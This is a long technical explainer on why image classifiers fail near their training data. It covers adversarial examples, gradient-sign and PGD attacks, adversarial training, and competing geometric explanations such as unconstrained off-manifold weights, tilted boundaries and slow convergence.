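# Why learned systems fail just outside their training data, and how adversarial examples exploit it

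## What it means to fail near the training data

Machine learning fits a program, usually a neural network, to examples instead of having someone write its rules by hand. The program can be right about nearly every new input of the same kind as its examples and still fail on an input that a person could not tell apart from one of them. The best-studied failures of this sort are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model errs even though the correct answer stays the same. They also occur in speech recognition, text analysis and control, but most of the research concerns images, where a small change is easy to measure and to judge by eye.

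### What test accuracy measures

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph represented as a list of d pixel values, and computes a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers, using weights chosen during training. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025, *A decade of adversarial examples*).

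Developers choose a network's weights using a loss function, which gives a large number when the network does badly on an example. They usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is close to 0 when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight, and gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss over the training set. Training repeats these two steps many thousands of times.

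Learning theorists treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Developers keep some of the examples out of training as a test set, and the network's test accuracy is the share of these it labels correctly. Because the test examples come from the same distribution, test accuracy estimates how often the network will be right on new examples drawn from it.

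Test accuracy estimates only how often a network is right on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set. Suppose the network is wrong everywhere in a region that contains, on average, one in a million of those inputs. A test set of 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of including even one image from that region, and the network could be 99.9999% accurate while failing on all of it. If the distribution gives a region no probability at all, no test set drawn from that distribution can measure the network's accuracy there.

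Even very rare errors can lie close to ordinary inputs. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones and is right on every irrational number but wrong on every rational one. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier's accuracy is perfect. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Nobody supposes that networks learn a rule this odd, but the example proves that a classifier can have perfect accuracy and still have an error right next to every input.

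Inputs can also drift away from the training data without an attacker, for example because of fog, a new camera, or a different hospital's scanner. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs met in use. When the shift arises naturally, the relevant measure is average performance over the inputs that occur, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case.

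### Budgets and robust accuracy

An attacker who may change an image in any way can replace a cat with a dog, so the definition needs a limit on the size of the change. This limit, the perturbation budget, is stated in a particular norm. The change can be written as a list of numbers δ, one for each pixel value. The L-infinity norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring signs. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares.

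Pixel values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value in the picture by up to eight of the original steps, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard whose standard budgets for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well over 0.5. Moving a single value by half the range stays within the L2 budget but far exceeds 8/255.

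Neither norm matches human vision closely. As Tanay and Griffin point out, the L-infinity norm assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to the same change in every pixel. Croce and colleagues accept that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Researchers still use these budgets because they are simple and small enough that no change within them should alter the correct label.

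Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run strong attacks and count the inputs on which every attack fails. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack may succeed on some of those inputs.

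A model's robust accuracy means very little without the name of the attack used to measure it, because a different attack can give a much lower figure. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, against 49 published models whose makers had reported robust accuracy. The figure dropped for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence went from a reported 31.4% to zero.

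### How researchers found the effect

Attacks on simple classifiers are older than the deep-learning boom. By 2004 spammers were getting past linear filters by adding innocent words to their messages. People were surprised that the best image networks had the same weakness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the change r of smallest L2 length that would make the network give x + r that label, while keeping all pixels in the valid range. They could not solve this exactly, so they approximated it with a standard gradient-based optimiser.

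"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that every image tested, on every network, could be misclassified after a small change. On MNIST, a set of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. With random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, 51% were still classified correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples built against one network can fool another trained on different images. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each. They then took adversarial examples built against a network from one half, enlarged the changes to about 0.1 per pixel, and tested them on networks from the other half. Those networks misclassified between 22% and 50% of them, compared with less than 3% of images altered by random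 noise of the same size. The weakness therefore cannot be just an accident of one network's starting weights or of one set of images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors sit in "pockets" that have extremely low probability yet are spread densely through the space, like the rational numbers. They did not explain why training would produce such pockets.

### Attacks that follow the gradient, and training against them

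Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Backpropagation, which gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, can just as easily give its derivative with respect to each pixel. Call this list of derivatives g. For a small change δ the loss goes up by roughly g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε, each product is largest when δᵢ equals ε with the same sign as gᵢ. The best single step is therefore

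δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this one step made a maxout network, a type then close to the state of the art, misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget sounds large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people read the altered digits without trouble.

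A deep network is not linear, so the best direction changes along the way. The stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step carries some pixel further than ε from its original value, the attack sets it back to the limit. Written out, with α for the step size and Π for this setting back (a projection),

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where L is the loss, θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

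Croce and Hein traced many inflated robustness figures to the use of the PGD attack with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. The network then looks robust even if it isn't. Dividing its scores by a constant leaves its answers unchanged but can restore a usable gradient, which lets the attack reveal the weakness.

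The same machinery works as a defence. Adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's current loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked images, whose average loss it lowers. In practice the developer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the weights on the results, and then attacks again, because the most damaging changes are different once the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed less computation. It gave equal weight to clean images and images altered by the single gradient-sign step, and it cut a maxout network's error on such altered images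 from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Adversarial training also helps against stronger attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.14% of clean test images correctly, and 44.04% under AutoAttack. Later models do better, but *VanillaBench* (2026) found that they are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks.

### The linear explanation

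Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain why such small changes matter. Its score is w·x, a weighted sum of the d pixel values, and the sign of the score determines the class. Changing the image by δ changes the score by w·δ. If the attacker gives every entry of δ the size ε and the sign of the matching weight, every contribution is positive, and the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If all the weights have size m, the increase is εmd.

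If a coin flip decides each sign instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation εm√d, so the typical movement is smaller than the aligned one by a factor of √d. (If the weights differ in size, the factor is less than √d.) For an MNIST digit, √d is 28. For a 224×224-pixel colour image, a common input size for networks trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, d is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 and √d is about 388.

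If d = 150,528, every weight is +0.001 or −0.001, and the budget is 8/255, the aligned change moves the score by about 4.7, while random signs typically move it by about 0.012. The attacker can then flip the label of an image with a score of 2 using less than half of the budget. For random signs at the full budget to flip it, they would need a deviation of about 164 standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the probability of that is below one in 10^5,800.

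So an engineer who tests this classifier with a billion random perturbations will see only correct answers and learn nothing about the attacker's perturbation. Increasing the noise wouldn't help, because a typical draw would reach the boundary only if the noise were 164 times larger. Noise that large would be about five times the whole range from black to white.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the square-root gap for linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to boundaries that curve gently enough. They also showed that an attacker who can only search a random subspace of m dimensions needs a change about √(d/m) times the smallest possible one. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the change is only about 10 times the smallest and may still be invisible.

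Adding random noise to images is a poor way to train a network against adversarial examples, for the same reason it is a poor way to test for them. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout network on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign examples, only slightly fewer than the 89.4% misclassified after training without noise.

The arithmetic is correct, but Tanay and Griffin argue that it doesn't explain adversarial examples. Their main objection is that the score w·x is also a sum over d pixels. If the score grows with d at the same rate as the attacker's change to it, the ratio between them stays constant and high dimension doesn't make the classifier more vulnerable. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s on the normal 28×28 digits and on the same digits enlarged to 200×200, which multiplies the dimension by about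 50. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. Interpolated pixels carry little new information, so the experiment doesn't test every way in which dimension can grow, but it does refute the claim that more inputs must mean more fragility.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. You have to turn the right half visibly grey to cross the classifier's decision boundary, and a person would then hesitate over the class.

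The √d gap between aligned and random changes still holds, but the objection shows that the gap alone doesn't make a model fragile. The worked example assumed a score of 2. With the same weights, and with scores measured from a uniform mid-grey picture, an image whose every pixel differed from grey in the direction that raises the score could score as high as 75, and a shift of 4.7 would not change its label. Linear models are fragile when natural images score low compared with the aligned change, which means the boundary runs close to the data. Linearity doesn't explain why the boundary should be that close.

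There is also direct evidence that deep networks are less linear than the argument needs. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that divides a line through input space into the exact segments on which a network is linear. They found the networks less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the linear explanation would suggest. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image. The linear account probably explains how small changes can add up, but not why trained networks are vulnerable to them.

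### The data manifold, the Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

The rival explanations share the terms "data manifold" and "off-manifold direction". The data manifold is the lower-dimensional set near which natural inputs are assumed to lie. Almost every point in the space of possible 224×224 pictures is static, like a picture filled with random pixel values, and natural images occupy a very thin part of that space. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images of one class vary along only about 20 dimensions in a space of 150,528. Brightening a photograph of a dog or turning the dog's head moves the image along the manifold. An off-manifold direction points away from it, and if the estimate is even roughly right, almost all directions do.

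The Jacobian describes how sensitive a network is at a particular input. It is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and multiplying it by a small change in the input gives approximately the change in the output. For the linear score above, the Jacobian is the row of weights, which is the same for every image. In a deep network it varies from image to image, and it may greatly amplify changes in some directions while shrinking changes in others.

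A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound, over all inputs, on how much the output changes per unit of change in the input. If the bound is small and the correct label leads by a wide margin, no perturbation within the allowed size can change the predicted label. But as Szegedy and colleagues stressed, a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because the output may never change that quickly near real data.

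There are several competing explanations for why trained networks are so sensitive in the places that attackers find. One is that if the training images never vary in some direction, the loss doesn't constrain how the network responds to changes in that direction. Another is depth, since layers that each enlarge a small difference slightly can together enlarge it enormously. Errors can also grow over time in a learned controller, such as one that steers a vehicle, because its actions affect its later inputs. A small error can lead to a situation the training data never contained, where the next error is larger. Other explanations concern features, the patterns a network picks up. Features may predict the label well on the training distribution and yet reverse under a tiny perturbation, or they may interfere with each other because the network packs too many of them into too few dimensions.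 There is also a geometric argument that in high-dimensional spaces even a very small set of errors can lie close to nearly every input. Some researchers think that stable, accurate networks exist but that the usual training methods fail to find them.

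## The view that training leaves some directions unconstrained

The corner pixels are black in nearly every MNIST digit, so their value is zero. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight attached to one of these pixels in proportion to the pixel's value, so the weight stays at or near its random starting value throughout training. This does no harm on ordinary digits, because the weight is multiplied by zero. But if an attacker brightens the corner, the untrained weight affects the network's output.

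Some researchers think that adversarial examples in general exist because natural images vary in few directions compared with the number of pixels, and training does little to constrain how the network responds to changes in any other direction. If they are right, this would explain why test accuracy gives no warning, since the test images don't vary in those directions either. It would also explain why a perturbation that makes a network label a cat as guacamole looks like faint noise rather than guacamole. Researchers have proved part of the argument for simple networks.

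### Weights that keep their random values

The theorem comes from Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their network has m hidden neurons and computes

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x).

Each neuron computes a weighted sum wᵢ·x of the d input values. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise it outputs zero. The output weight uᵢ is either 1/√m or −1/√m, chosen at random and never trained. The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. Every entry of wᵢ starts as a random draw from a Gaussian with variance 1/d, and gradient descent adjusts it to lower the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy.

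Now suppose all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, so that there are ℓ directions in which the data never vary. For a training example x with label y (+1 or −1), the derivative of the loss L with respect to the weights of an active neuron is

L′(y·N(x)) · y · uᵢ · x,

and for an inactive neuron it is zero. Everything in front of x is a single number, so each update adds a multiple of some training example to wᵢ. If the examples all lie in P, the updates do too. The part of wᵢ orthogonal to P, written ŵᵢ, never changes. Longer training doesn't alter it, and neither does more data from the same subspace.

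This fixes the slope of the network in the missing directions. At an input x₀ in P, the orthogonal part of the gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active neurons. If k neurons are active, that is a sum of k independent random vectors with ℓ entries each, and every entry has variance 1/(md). (Which neurons are active doesn't depend on the ŵᵢ, because x₀ has no orthogonal part for them to multiply.) The squared length of the sum is therefore about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length is at least

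√( kℓ / (2md) ).

One of their experiments reduces MNIST, where d = 784, to its first 32 principal components, the directions in which the digits vary most, leaving ℓ = 752 orthogonal dimensions. With half of the neurons active, the bound is √(0.5 × 752 / (2 × 784)), or about 0.49, and the probability that the bound fails is below 10⁻²⁰. As long as the same neurons stay active, moving the image one unit in the steepest orthogonal direction changes the output by at least about 0.49.

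Whether a perturbation is large depends on the size of the image. If the pixel values are around 1, an MNIST-sized input has length √784 = 28. Bringing an output of 5 down to zero at a slope of 0.49 takes about 10 units, which is a large change at more than a third of that length. With 150,528 pixel values and nearly all directions missing from the data, the slope is still about 0.5 and the distance still about 10, but the image now has length 388, so the change is less than 3% of its length. The outputs don't grow enough to offset this, because the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as they grow, and training effectively stops once the smallest correct output is on the order of log²d.

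### From a steep slope to a changed label

A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because it only describes how the output changes close to x₀. Farther away, inactive neurons can switch on and push the output back up, and neurons that were pulling it down can switch off, so an output of 5 might fall to 4 and then level out.

Melamed and colleagues get around this by choosing a direction other than the gradient. For an image with a positive output they use

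z = α · ( Σ ŵᵢ over neurons with uᵢ < 0 − Σ ŵᵢ over neurons with uᵢ > 0 ),

and for a negative output the opposite. The number α sets the length. Both sums include the inactive neurons. For a neuron with negative uᵢ, its own term in z raises its input by α times the squared length of ŵᵢ, which is about αℓ/d. The terms from all the other neurons add random interference of about α√(ℓm)/d. When ℓ is much larger than m, the interference is too weak to matter. Every neuron that lowers the output then receives more input, every neuron that raises it receives less, and a large enough α must flip the sign.

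The second theorem gives the length that suffices:

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the current label. Apart from its sign and length, z is the same for every image. One fixed pattern therefore works against the whole data set.

The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which is very restrictive. With d = 784, ℓ must be at least 567 for three hidden neurons and 906 for four, so with ℓ = 752 the theorem covers networks of at most three neurons. Even for those networks, the guarantee is weak. If one of the three neurons is active with the opposing sign, the guaranteed length is about 35 times the output, which for an output of 1 exceeds the length of the image. At ImageNet size, the condition still allows only about 200 neurons. The theorem therefore describes scaling when d is huge, but is almost uninformative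 about any MNIST network that someone would use. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and their experiments support this, because the effect also appears in networks that violate the condition by a wide margin.

### Shrinking the leftover weights

In the smallest of these experiments, Melamed and colleagues trained all layers of a network with 100 hidden neurons, from a standard random initialization, on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane. The network separates the points along the line, but its decision boundary also runs close beside them, so a small step off the line changes the predicted label. The same happened with 25 points on a flat grid in three dimensions, and with a five-layer network.

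If leftover random weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it, and one way to do that is to initialize the network with smaller weights. When the initial weights have standard deviation β, the orthogonal slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Setting β to 1/(d√2) instead of the usual 1/√d lowers this bound to 1/√d, or 0.036 for MNIST. Changing a label then takes a perturbation about as long as the image itself.

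The other remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Each training step of size η then multiplies ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ. The gradient from the data counteracts this shrinkage only for the weights inside P, so ŵᵢ decays towards zero. The decay can be slow. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, halving ŵᵢ takes about 6,900 steps.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using both MNIST reduced to 32 dimensions and random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions. They attacked 200 points with PGD in three ways: without restriction, only inside the data subspace, and only orthogonal to it. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor pushed the boundary further away for the orthogonal and unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference to attacks inside the subspace. This is good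 evidence for the mechanism, since changing the supposed cause affected the attacks it should affect and barely changed the others. However, the experimenters had forced the data into a subspace, and the evidence is limited to such data.

Real images only come close to lying in a lower-dimensional subspace. In MNIST, 153 principal components account for 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 do. The images still vary a little in the remaining directions, so the weights there receive some gradient.

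### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin had already worked out how a little variation can affect a linear classifier. For example, suppose one class is centred at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and the second coordinate of the data stays very close to zero. The obvious boundary is the vertical line halfway between the centres, 1 unit from each. This is the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average is closer.

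If the boundary is rotated by an angle θ, its distance from each centre falls to cos θ. At 89 degrees that is about 0.017, so a perturbation 57 times smaller is enough to cross it. The classifier still makes no new errors near the centres unless the second coordinate differs from its value at the centre by more than about 0.017. The less the data vary in that coordinate, the further the boundary can tilt without reducing accuracy. Tanay and Griffin call θ the deviation angle and show that it determines how strong the adversarial examples are.

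In Melamed and colleagues' theorem, the weights in the missing directions are left over from their random starting values. Tanay and Griffin allow that training itself may also tilt the boundary. A direction in which the data vary little may help to fit the last few training examples, and a weakly regularised classifier will use it, in effect overfitting. In their experiments with linear support vector machines (classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes), very weak regularisation produced strong adversarial examples, while very strong regularisation brought the boundary back towards the nearest-centroid one and left only weak adversarial examples. Keeping the boundary upright reduced accuracy, however. Their classifier for 3s and 7s had an error rate of 2.7%, and they note that less regularisation would have lowered it.

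*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. The loss gradient is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, so once the boundary is perpendicular to the data manifold, the gradient should point along the manifold. That would explain why perturbations computed against adversarially trained networks tend to look like meaningful changes to the picture.

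### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes how such a boundary forms in a deep network. It represents all the training images as red and blue points on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a three-dimensional cube. When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on data like this, the boundary was closer to a second horizontal sheet than to the vertical walls one would expect between the red and blue clusters. This second sheet lay almost on top of the data, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones.

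They describe two phases of training. In the first few passes through the data (epochs), the boundary moves quickly towards the whole image manifold, in a phase they call clinging. It then slowly develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training example on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's output changes very steeply in the vertical direction. This steep slope makes training easier, but it also allows a tiny vertical step to move an image across the boundary.

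On this account, the space above and below the manifold is full of pseudo-images that the network classifies as cats or guacamole although they look like neither. Salvatore and colleagues report results that fit this account. For a wide range of models on RobustBench, they started from random pixels and searched for the nearest image that the model would assign to a given class. The squared L2 distance to the set of such images was about 600 when the set had few dimensions, and fell towards zero as the number of dimensions grew.

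The evidence for clinging is weaker in real networks than in toy ones. Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary while training a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. The distance fell over the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as their model predicts. But it was small to begin with, because in high dimensions even a random boundary passes close to most points.

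They also measured whether attacks leave the manifold. Nobody can describe the manifold of natural images exactly, so they approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Small changes to an image's code show which directions lie along the manifold near that image. The codes had 16 entries for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they trained the autoencoder on only two classes from each data set.

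They then split each PGD perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and separately ran attacks restricted to one set of directions.

| Images | Whole perturbation ÷ its on-manifold part, random direction | The same ratio, PGD attack | Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance needed without restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
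| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

Attacks that had to stay on the manifold needed perturbations about four to six times longer than unrestricted attacks did, while those that had to stay off it needed perturbations only 1 to 3% longer. The on-manifold part of an unrestricted perturbation contributed 8% of its effect on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

These numbers mostly follow from the dimensions involved. A random direction in a space of n dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a manifold of k dimensions when n is much larger than k, with an expected ratio of about √(n/k). The attacks lie closer to the manifold than random directions do on MNIST and ImageNet, and further from it only on CIFAR-10. If training specifically created steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold, the ratios should be clearly above the random ones on all three datasets. Shamir and colleagues suggest that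 MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it, but this does not explain the ImageNet result.

The last two columns are in effect one measurement. For a network that is roughly linear near the image, an attack on the manifold can use only the on-manifold part of the gradient, so the extra distance it needs must equal the ratio in the second-to-last column. The two columns do nearly agree.

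The approximation to the manifold is also rough. In the paper, the average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction is 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while the unrestricted attacks moved the images by only about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15. Shamir and colleagues therefore estimated the manifold's directions at a point much further from the image than the adversarial example was. Still, the split produces sensible pictures for the smaller images. When an attack changes an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part tends to open the loops of the 8, and when an attack changes a plane into a ship, that part turns the grass blue.

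Adversarial examples built against one network can fool another, which is harder to explain. Shamir and colleagues name this as the main open question for their model. If leftover random weights were the only cause, it shouldn't happen. The universal perturbation of Melamed and colleagues is a combination of one network's random starting weights, so a network with different starting weights would have a different perturbation. In 752 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two such random directions is typically about 1/√752, or 0.04, so the first network's perturbation would lose nearly all of its effect on the second network. Yet the perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues often worked even on networks trained on different digits. Something the networks have in common must therefore contribute, and Shamir and colleagues hope that it is the shape of the image manifold.

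### Curved data and the dimension gap

The proof about frozen weights can fail when the manifold is curved. If the data lie on a circle, the vertical direction points off the manifold at the top but runs along it at the side, so examples from the side train the weights for vertical changes. With enough curvature, the data can cover every direction somewhere, and no part of any weight vector stays frozen. Natural images seem to lie on a manifold that is curved in this way. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, list estimates of between 13 and 38 for the number of directions in which MNIST digits vary locally, whereas it takes 153 components to capture 95% of their overall variance.

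Melamed and colleagues state the curved case as an open problem. Their proof also doesn't cover deeper networks or convolutional networks, the standard type for images, which apply the same small filter at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks, but only with random weights. Results for random weights explain why a network is fragile before training, but training could in principle remove that fragility.

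Haldar and colleagues also object to the flat case. Once a network has classified all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the logistic loss by making its weights larger, and in the limit they grow without bound. The frozen part stays the same size, so its share of the weights shrinks toward zero. The weakness that Melamed and colleagues found would then come from starting with large random weights and stopping training early. Haldar and colleagues accept that real training always stops early, but they don't think this is the main cause.

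In their own model, the data form several clusters. Inputs within a cluster vary in only a few directions, and the number of those directions is the intrinsic dimension. The ambient dimension is the number of pixel values, and the gap g is the difference between the two. Each cluster also has a random offset that separates it from the others, partly in directions in which no cluster varies internally. After full convergence, the network's weights are weighted sums of the training examples, offsets included, so the weights keep a component in those directions that an attacker can use. They prove that as g grows, the L2 size of an off-manifold perturbation sufficient to fool the network levels off, while its L-infinity size goes to zero. The L-infinity size shrinks because a perturbation of fixed length spread over g pixels changes each one by only about 1/√g.

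This explanation is not quite the same, because training partly constrained these directions. The offsets differ between clusters, and clusters have labels, so these directions helped the network tell the training examples apart, and it put weight on them. But the training data included no examples of an image from one cluster moved in the direction of another cluster's offset.

In simulations by Haldar and colleagues with an intrinsic dimension of 100, a larger ambient dimension made unrestricted attacks point further off the manifold. Starting with smaller weights or adding L2 regularisation improved robustness only slightly, so the two remedies of Melamed and colleagues don't seem to carry over to clustered data. Haldar's group also put grey borders around MNIST digits, which adds pixels but no information. As the border widened, smaller perturbations fooled the network, until their L2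 size levelled off as predicted.

For a more natural test, they trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The number of pixel values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. Some of this added vulnerability arises because a fixed L-infinity budget allows a perturbation with an L2 length proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixel values. That length is five times greater at 320 pixels than at 64.

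*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found a similar effect in image collections built to isolate resolution. In one collection, VegSeed, the average squared change per pixel that an attack needed fell about 15-fold as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. But the number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the total L2 length of the perturbation increased by a factor of about 1.6. Higher resolution lets an attacker change each pixel less, but whether it brings the boundary closer in L2 distance is much less clear. The paper leaves open whether the effect comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

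### Directions that training reaches too slowly

Earlier attempts to make networks robust by reducing images to their principal components mostly failed, which suggests that unused dimensions are not the whole problem. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) start from this failure in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They treat "off-manifold" as a matter of degree, applying the term to any direction in which the data vary little, and argue that gradient descent learns such directions correctly but far too slowly.

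The reason is a standard problem in optimisation called ill-conditioning. The curvature of the loss in a given direction of the weights is roughly proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. Gradient descent with step size α multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature h by about 1 − αh at every step. If α is much larger than 1/h for the most curved direction, the weights overshoot, so the directions of high variance limit the step size for all the others. Write σ_on for the standard deviation of the data along the manifold and σ_off for the standard deviation off it. The number of steps needed in the off-manifold directions then grows as

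(σ_on / σ_off)².

If the data vary 100 times less in one direction than in another, training needs 10,000 times as many steps to get the weights right in the first direction. Haldar and colleagues prove results of this form for logistic regression and a two-layer linear network.

Slow learning in those directions matters only if the network needs them. Haldar and colleagues give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. The presence of a beak separates these cases too, although it has little variance. The network quickly learns to use wing length, and the loss falls to the order of ν·log 2, where ν measures how much the classes overlap in wing length. With an overlap of 1%, that is about 0.007, low enough that training looks finished. The boundary is still badly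 tilted, because the network has hardly begun to use the beak. This also suggests why keeping only the main principal components doesn't help, since that discards low-variance directions, including the beak.

The same reasoning can explain why random noise fails as a defence. Noise gives the data some variance in every direction, but it affects the loss too little for training to correct the leftover weights much. With the slope of 0.49 from the MNIST calculation, adding ±0.25 at random to each pixel changes the output by only about 0.12. A perturbation of the same L2 length that follows the gradient changes it by about 3.4, so adversarial training puts much stronger pressure on those weights.

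If slow convergence is the cause, ordinary training should eventually produce robust networks, even without adversarial examples in the training data. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under PGD kept rising for far longer. It rose faster with KFAC, a method that approximates the curvature and takes larger steps in flat directions. With KFAC, accuracy on MNIST under an L-infinity budget of 0.3 reached about 80%, compared with the 3.5% Mądry and colleagues had reported for an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy reached about 60% at a budget of 8/255 after 4,000 epochs without KFAC.

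The 60% figure is hard to believe because it is higher than the 44% that the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues keeps under AutoAttack, and no one expects ordinary training to produce more robustness than adversarial training. The figure was measured with PGD, which can make extremely confident networks look robust because their gradients are too small for it to follow. Training for thousands of epochs after the loss has reached zero is likely to produce such a network. The rise in accuracy may be partly real, but it would take a stronger attack to tell.

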